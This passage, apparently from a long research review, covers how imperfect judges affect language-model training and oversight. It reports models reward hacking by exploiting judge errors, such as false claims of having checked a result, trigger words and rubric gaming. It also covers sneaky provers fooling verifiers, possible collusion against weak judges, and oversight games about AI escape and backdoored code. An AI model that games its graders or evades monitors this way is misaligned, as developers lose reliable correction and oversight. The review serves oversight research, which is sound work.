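| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The model improved whenever t − f was positive and lost almost all its ability when t − f was slightly negative. Accuracy rose throughout training in the positive cases, so more steps might have closed some of the gap to training with a perfect judge, but Rad and colleagues did not test this. Their theory also predicts a permanent loss if training includes a KL penalty. The penalty pulls the model towards its old behaviour, and the model settles where this pull balances the reward. A weaker reward signal moves that point closer to where the model started.

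With t − f at 0.3, a strict judge that never passed a wrong answer produced a better model than a lenient one that passed every correct answer. This may be because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the strict judge rewards few answers, so the standard deviation is 0.19 and the average advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by 1.55. With the lenient judge, the standard deviation is 0.44 and the difference is 0.68.

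Some experiments found little harm from random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short programs. For some problems, they reversed every test result for all attempts, so that the worst attempts got the highest scores. When they did this up to 20% of the time, the final score stayed within one point of the score from training with correct grades. At 30%, it was about two points lower, though the drop could be somewhat larger given the spread between runs. Errors in individual attempts did more harm at the same rate. At 10%, they lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing the results for all attempts at a problem lowered it to 0.891.

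Models also differ in how much error they can tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 72.0% on a MATH test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, even though t − f was still 0.4.

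### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Random grading errors are easier to deal with, because the graded model can't do anything to cause them. But a judge model may make the same mistake every time it sees a certain phrase or style, and the graded model can then learn to use that phrase or style.

Take the same judge, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, and a model that is right 60% of the time. Suppose that a few of its wrong answers include a false claim to have checked the result, and that the judge always accepts this claim:

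| Attempt | Share of attempts | Judge's pass rate | Advantage before normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Wrong, no claim | 35% | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Wrong, with false claim | 5% | 1.0 | +0.4 |

The judge passes 30% of wrong answers overall, as before, but training now reinforces each false claim twice as strongly as each correct answer. If false claims eventually make up 60% of attempts and correct answers only 30%, the same judge will pass 89% of wrong answers, and t − f will fall to −0.09. This happens because the model will then mostly write answers that the judge gets wrong.

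In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random grading errors with errors that a model could learn to trigger. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, so they could check every answer perfectly and then insert errors into the grades. The table gives test accuracy after training, in percent.

| Error in the grades | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
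| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The models started at 20.6% and 16.2%, so most of these errors caused a forgone gain. Only the "python" rule caused a decline.

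The two words had different effects because the models used them differently. They put "Certainly" at the start of an ordinary solution. Nearly every attempt then passed, which left them little to learn from, but they kept the arithmetic they had already learned. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output, so training reinforced a bad way of solving the problem.

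To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues took attempts the model made before training and averaged the true advantage of those that contained a given phrase. They then tested 51 three-word phrases in separate training runs. Rewarding a phrase that was common and associated with worse answers tended to cause collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of attempts, and when it was rewarded, the model began to repeat the prompt and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers but appeared in only 5.9% of attempts. The model learned to solve the problems before it learned to use that phrase, and it reached 89% accuracy.

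A judge's initial error rate therefore poorly predicts the result of training. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but produced a worse model. Making the "python" rule less reliable removed most of the harm. When the word earned a pass only half the time, the models no longer exploited it, because correct answers always passed and so earned more reward.

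Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. But if a judge rejects every correct answer in some subject, the model gets no signal from that subject.

### Training with language models as judges

Plesner and colleagues also replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The model in training had 8 billion parameters, and the judges were Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion. Before training, the model's score, which is roughly the share of unit tests passed, was 0.487.

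Training with real unit tests brought the model to a best score of 0.900, compared with 0.871 with the 30-billion-parameter judge and only 0.704 with the 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score peaked early and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's grades kept rising. The model still finished well above its starting level, but it improved much less than it did with unit tests. The setup closely matches a weaker partner grading a stronger model, but the results come from one run per judge and 90 test problems. Some of the improvement also came from learning to finish within the length limit.

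Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model worse than it was before training, while judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved it. These thresholds probably depend on the task, since judges with the same accuracy can make very different kinds of errors.

A judge can also become less reliable as the model it grades improves. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements in which a judge without access to the right answer caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. In the earlier formula, f would be 0.32 for the weak models and 0.83 for the strong ones, so the judge would have to pass more than 83% of the strong models' correct answers for training to help. The study compared different models rather than one model during training, but it suggests that a frozen judge could be good enough at the start of a run and harmful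 by the end.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this kind of harm during training. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered medical and science questions, and a judge marked each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A panel of three much stronger models marked the same answers, but only for evaluation. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its judgments on medical answers, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

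Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the rubric items for which the model had newly earned credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these items that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was still improving at the end.

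Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit for an item with two requirements when the answer met only one, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. The pattern was much the same with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models in place of the 7-billion one, so a larger model didn't make the problem noticeably worse. GPT-4o-mini is weaker than the other judge and the panel, but it was probably more capable than the 7-billion-parameter model it graded. A model can therefore exploit a judge's errors even when the judge is the more capable of the two.

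However, a better judge can't make up for a bad rubric. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, strong judges comparing answers without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's items but were less accurate and less concise.

A developer needs a measure of quality other than the judge's score to find out whether a model is exploiting that judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias while true quality stalls or falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias in favour of every answer can't make a stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, so that combination is a sign of exploitation.

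The second judge may be vulnerable too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard and trained smaller judges on its preferences. The judges that answered directly were easy to exploit. Training with judges that reasoned first produced models that also scored well with GPT-OSS-120B, partly because they had learned to write text that deceives language models in general.

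If a perfect checker is available, occasional grades from it help. In the arithmetic experiments, using it on every tenth step mostly prevented the models from levelling off early, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Developers can also train the judge on the tricks that fool it. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, this prevented all eight collapses caused by wrongly accepted answers, although a fresh search still found tricks that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

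### Prover-verifier games

Prover-verifier games make this search for tricks part of the training. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, judges them. The aim is a prover whose correct solutions are easy to check and a verifier that wrong solutions can't easily fool. Anil and colleagues proposed the idea in 2021, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied it to grade-school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. In their main example, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round works as follows:

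1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.
2. The prover receives new problems with an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role a wrong solution that the verifier finds convincing.
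3. A program checks the final answer, and the prover trains on a reward that combines this check with the verifier's score.
4. The sneaky solutions join the verifier's examples for the next round. Both models restart from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data carries over.

Unlike the judges described above, the verifier only partly controls the reward. A helpful prover whose solution scores 0.5 above average gets +0.5 if the answer is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. Any solution that scores below average gets −1.

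Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version in which the verifier's score was the only reward. The prover then learned to fool the verifier, and the researchers stopped each round once the verifier's accuracy had fallen below 20%. This generally took more steps in later rounds, and some medium-sized verifiers eventually stayed at or above 20% for a full run of 8,000 steps. But this version did not make the solutions noticeably easier for people to judge.

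In the full game, the verifier also became harder to fool, and the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. To see whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When the prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. With the game, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, although the prover had become much better at mathematics.

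In exchange, the prover was less accurate than when it trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as roughly 60% and 80%. This loss is the legibility tax. The helpful prover still improved on its starting accuracy, but by less than it could have.

### A weak judge or too many jobs?

The tax could come from the judge's weakness. If a small verifier can follow only simple arguments, the prover has to give up solutions that are correct but too hard to check. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard to read. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and produced a prover that was both weak and hard to follow. Between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute, the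 verifier's size made little difference to training. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune the settings for each size, so poor settings may explain some of the failures at the extremes.

The other possibility is that one model was trained to do too much at once. It had to find the answer and prove it in the same text, with no private space for rough work, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the tax look larger than necessary. The same weights also had to play the sneaky role, which may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round.

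The reward also favored persuasion over accuracy. A correct solution with a verifier score slightly below average got a reward of −1, while a wrong one with a score 0.2 above average got −0.2. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

Kim and Lee separate solving a problem from making the solution easy to check. They first train a solver only for correct answers and freeze it. They then train a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it is given the right answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation is penalized for being convincing, so the translator has no incentive to hide the solver's mistakes.

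The solver and translator both started as Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. On GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K, the untrained model solved 9.6% of problems and the trained solver solved 57.0%. The solver followed by the translator reached 56.9%. A single prover trained in the older way reached 22.3%.

The comparison with the older method is not very reliable. The 22.3% score comes from Kim and Lee's reimplementation on a weak base model. It is 61% below the solver's score, while the loss in the original experiment was about 25%, so the reimplementation may exaggerate the problem. Kim and Lee also note that their single prover had no separate reasoning step before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of the loss.

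The translator's high score is also weak evidence that its text is easier to check. It kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, but a translator that copied the solver's text would have scored 57.0%. The evidence for better legibility is that the translations became shorter and more structured, and the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the solutions more accurately.

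Even so, having one model do several jobs seems more likely to explain most of the tax, at least in grade-school mathematics, where a small model can probably follow a well-written solution to most problems. Tandem training, in which the weaker model helps write the answer instead of grading it, also made a stronger model easier to follow, with a loss of less than one point. A better test would use harder problems and compare the methods when people check their answers equally accurately. Separating the jobs preserves the solver's accuracy, but it doesn't make an answer checkable if the correct solution is too difficult for the judge in any form. A translation can also differ from the solver's own reasoning, so it can help a person check an answer without showing how the solver found it.

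## Older models overseeing newer ones

The best judge available for a new model is often its predecessor. People can check only a small part of what a new model writes, so developers have other models label its training data, grade its attempts and watch for misbehaviour. No model is stronger than the newest one, but developers also understand it least. They have more reason to trust an older model because they have had more time to find its faults.

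New models often cost less per token than the large models they replace, so an older model isn't necessarily a cheaper overseer. The cheapest overseer may be a small version of the newest model. But developers often distill small versions from larger ones, so the small version may share the faults it is supposed to catch.

Developers don't always prefer an older model as the overseer. In 2026, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents mainly with its most capable model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, and had people review the more serious cases. Because a model might fail to report misbehaviour by its own copies, OpenAI also ran other monitors, including older models, on the same transcripts. That risk was presumably easier to accept because OpenAI had so far found agents that were too eager to finish a task but none that were scheming. A monitor's mistakes also don't change the monitored model's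 weights unless the developer trains on the monitor's verdicts.

### Learning from an older model's labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models using only labels from weaker models. The student sometimes became more accurate than its supervisor, which the researchers called weak-to-strong generalization. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level student recovered a substantial part of the gap between itself and a GPT-2-level supervisor.

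*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) credits the same work with the usual measure of success:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's score, "ceiling" is the student's score after training on correct labels, and "result" is the student's score after training on the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the result is 75, the student has recovered half the gap. It scores 15 points higher than its supervisor but forgoes another 15 that it would have gained from correct labels.

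The formula leaves out the student's starting score. If the student in this example had scored 78 before training, the supervisor's labels would have made it three points worse, and the performance gap recovered would still be 0.5.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports all four scores. The experiments used 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

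| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1 |
| Supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5 |
| Student after training on correct labels | 86.3 |

These averages correspond to a performance gap recovered of about 0.46. However, the supervisors had already trained on each task, so they started 4.1 points ahead of the students. By solo score, the larger model was at first the weaker partner, as in most of the distillation experiments with small expert teachers. The results show that a small specialist can teach a larger model, but they are weaker evidence about a student that is already ahead of its supervisor.

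Goel and colleagues measured how often students copy their supervisors' errors, using test questions that the supervisor got wrong and that the student could answer after training on correct labels. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly, so they avoided most of the errors. They also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, so the supervisors had passed on some knowledge that the students lacked. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student that made full use of both sources could reach 89.2%, almost three points above the usual ceiling.

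Longer training can make a student copy its supervisor more. In synthetic experiments, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) found that a student with good pretraining quickly outperformed its supervisor, then slowly fell back towards the supervisor's level as training continued. A student with poor pretraining never outperformed its supervisor.

### Which errors a student inherits

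Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why a student copies some errors and not others. For a simple class of linear students, they divide the supervisor's squared error into two parts:

supervisor's error = part the student can represent + part it can't

student's error = its error with correct labels + part it can represent

Suppose the student would have an error of 0.5 even with correct labels. One supervisor has an error of 5, but the student can represent only 1 of that. Another has an error of 3, and the student can represent all of it. The student ends up with an error of 1.5 after learning from the first supervisor and 3.5 after learning from the second, even though the first is less accurate.

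A newer model can pick up an older model's errors if they follow a pattern it can learn. For example, if the older model rates long answers too highly, the newer model can easily learn to do the same. It is less likely to reproduce errors with no pattern it can detect, such as random grading mistakes.

A developer can't always tell from the labels which kind of error a supervisor makes. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors' labels are identical and only the correct answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 3 lower than the supervisor's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. The developer can't distinguish the two situations with any amount of unlabelled data, and so needs some correct labels. In their theory, the number of correct labels needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how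 complex the student is. The proofs don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, which can change what the student is able to represent.

### Deciding which labels to trust

Wrong labels do the most damage when the supervisor is confident in them. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that such labels can destabilize a student's learning entirely if the new examples differ from those the supervisor was trained on. It therefore trains a network to predict from internal activations which labels are correct, so that the student can ignore the others.

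The best recent results also come from methods that treat labels unequally. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters supervise a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion in predicting which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. A team of nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days.

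One of the agents' methods estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the method moves the label towards the student's own judgement from before training. This recovered 0.78 of the gap. But when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. They think this was because they didn't get clear enough initial judgements from the larger model.

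The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and kept the best. The score of 0.97 is therefore probably higher than the same method would get on a fresh test.

These methods may also defeat part of the purpose of using an older supervisor. If a developer uses an older model because the newer one's judgement isn't yet trustworthy, correcting the labels with the newer model's judgement makes them depend partly on the judgement the developer doesn't trust. The correction makes more sense when the main concern is the older model's lack of skill.

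### Measuring a newer model with an older judge

An older model can also evaluate a newer one without training it. The older model's errors can then mislead the developer about how good the newer model is, but they can't make it worse.

Suppose an older judge correctly answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. Two newer models get those 80 right, and of the remaining 20, one gets 5 right and the other gets 10, so their true scores are 85 and 90. The judge marks an answer wrong whenever it disagrees, so it gives the first model 95 and the second 90. Their order is reversed because the judge penalizes each model for the questions that the model got right and the judge got wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on two-answer questions when the newer models are right wherever the judge is. In a more realistic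 test, Llama-3-70B had an accuracy of 79% on MMLU, but its labels still put the ten best models badly out of order.

The usual remedy is to have people label a small random sample and use it to correct the judge's average:

estimate = judge's average on many answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

This gives the right score on average, whatever the judge's bias. The question is how many human labels it saves. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method of this kind can make the human labels worth more than

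1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers. The factor is therefore at most 2, and a weaker judge can save at most half of the human labels, even if it grades millions of answers.

The saving in human labels is often smaller. If a newer model is right 90% of the time and an older judge correctly judges 85% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels (ρ²) is about 0.26. With unlimited verdicts from that judge, 1,000 human labels are about as informative as 1,350 would be without it.

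In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but Llama-3.1-405B still saved less than half the labels when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

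The proof assumes that people label a random sample, that each answer is either right or wrong, and that judging is about as hard as answering. The last assumption matters most for older judges. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a judge can be more reliable than the model it evaluates, even if it couldn't have done the task itself. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for the standard correction rises from 2 to 4. The limit also applies only to measuring an average score, so an older model can still help find individual failures that a person then confirms.

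An older judge may have another disadvantage if it was trained only on older models' answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, 2026) tested this with pairs of answers to competition mathematics problems, one correct and one wrong, both written by the same model. They trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on answers from weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

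Outdated examples explain part of the loss, since judges trained on the stronger models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points better at judging those answers than judges trained on the weaker models' answers. The stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Training on newer answers did little harm to the judges' accuracy on older ones, with changes ranging from −3.3 to +2.1 points. A developer can therefore keep an older judge useful for longer by retraining it on the newer model's answers, as long as someone can supply the correct verdicts.

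### Different errors or fewer errors

Lower skill might be acceptable if an older model makes different mistakes from the one it oversees. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues measure how much more they agree than their accuracy would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they should agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 94% of the time, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. The full measure uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

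Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct answers, and found that the judges favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84 across the judges. Some of this is because better models resemble good judges more, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after accounting for accuracy.

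Similarity also matters when the supervisor provides labels. Students improved more when their supervisor's errors differed from their own. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Different errors therefore seem to help, though much of the original correlation reflected that difference in accuracy.

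Whether an older overseer is worth its lower skill depends on both quantities. As a rough model,

share of errors caught = (1 − share the overseer would also make) × detection rate on the rest

Suppose an overseer of the same generation shares 60% of the newer model's mistakes, and so misses them, but detects 80% of the rest. It catches 32% of all the mistakes. An older model that shares only 30% of the mistakes and detects half of the rest catches 35%. If it detected only 40% of the rest, it would catch 28%. A less skilled overseer may also raise more false alarms, which this calculation leaves out.

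Independent overseers are getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, so a second frontier model is less independent than it looks. But they compared models of similar capability, so the result doesn't show how much an older model's errors differ from its successor's. The two may share training data, or the older model may have generated some of the newer one's. For example, the two R1-Distill models seemed to give nearly the same probabilities despite their different scores.

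A developer can use more than one overseer. An older model can check the cases on which newer monitors agree, and a panel that averages its members' ratings can limit the effect of one bad member. Compromise similarly protected teams from a saboteur in experiments by Pappu and colleagues.

### How far apart the models can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the capability gap. They had models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other, the overseer, tries to stop it. They rated general ability with Elo scores, which come from chess. The side with a score of E₁ beats the side with a score of E₂ with probability

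1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A model 400 points behind would therefore win about 9% of direct comparisons. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds across a gap of that size when the developer uses the best number of intermediate models.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7 |
| Mafia | Find the hidden culprit in a group | 13.5 |
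| Backdoor code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4 |

Success was even lower for larger gaps. Debate had a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge guessing between two sides would be right half the time. More encouragingly, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while stronger judges did better. Two other sets of questions showed a similar pattern, but on a fourth, neither the debaters' ability nor the judge's made much difference. The setup also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but two capable models might cooperate to deceive a weaker judge.

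In the coding game, more capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked. The backdoors that worked were no harder to detect. Part of the decline in oversight therefore came from the stronger model's general competence rather than greater skill at deception.

Engels and colleagues also consider using each generation to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two models are equally capable. Direct oversight across a 400-point gap then succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate generation, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. A second intermediate generation lowers the overall success rate to 56%. If the overseer has no built-in advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time, and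 adding one intermediate generation reduces this to 6%.

More generations can therefore help when the task favours the overseer, but otherwise they add chances to fail. The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that a model that passes is a trustworthy overseer. An error that carries over from one generation to the next would violate both assumptions.

The games use a single number for ability, but some strong models are much easier to check than others. Roytburg and colleagues, who tested how well small models could continue stronger models' reasoning, also asked small monitors whether complete solutions were correct. On mathematics problems, the more useful a model's reasoning was to small models, the more often a monitor was right when it called that model's solution wrong. The rank correlation was 0.87 to 0.90 for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini.

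For mistakes the models had made naturally, the monitors' performance varied widely from model to model. Their F1 score, which combines the share of wrong solutions they catch with the share of their alarms that are correct, was 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.80 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It was 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, and 0.63 for the less accurate GPT-OSS-20B. An older monitor that works well on one new model may therefore do badly on another of similar strength.

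Clear reasoning helped less when the monitor lacked the necessary knowledge. On logic puzzles, it reduced false alarms but didn't help the monitor find more errors. On graduate-level science questions, the link between clarity and monitoring performance disappeared after accounting for the length of the reasoning, presumably because a small model can't check a fact it doesn't know. Roytburg and colleagues also found that scores from three existing reward models were almost unrelated to how useful correct reasoning was to weaker models. Training with such rewards alone is therefore unlikely to make a newer model easier to oversee, and training specifically for easier oversight can reduce accuracy, as the legibility tax shows.

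### Keeping an older model's errors out of the weights

These are reasons to give an older model jobs in which its mistakes don't become training targets. It can flag transcripts for people to read, choose which answers people should check, or give a second opinion on a newer monitor's verdicts. Its mistakes in these jobs waste time or let some failures through, but they don't affect the newer model's training unless the developer later uses the flags to select training data or penalize the model.

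An older model can also contribute to a task without supplying the goal. Liang and colleagues summarize CoWeST, a 2025 method by Jiao and colleagues in which a small trained collaborator writes drafts and background notes and a frozen stronger model refines them. If the stronger model needs to learn, on-policy reverse distillation lets an older model change the size of the stronger model's updates while a checking program decides their direction.

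Sometimes the developer has no program to check answers and too few human labels, so it has to train the newer model on the older model's judgements. It can measure the harm this does on a smaller task that has correct labels. The developer trains one copy of the newer model on the older model's labels and another on the correct ones, then compares both with the starting model. This shows whether the older model's labels made the newer model worse or only improved it less than correct labels would have. Testing at several points during training shows when the newer model's performance starts to fall towards the older model's. The test has to be large, because with 1,000 questions and an accuracy of around 80%, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and a loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed. The developer also needs to repeat the comparison for each new generation,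 because the same older model will be further behind the next one.
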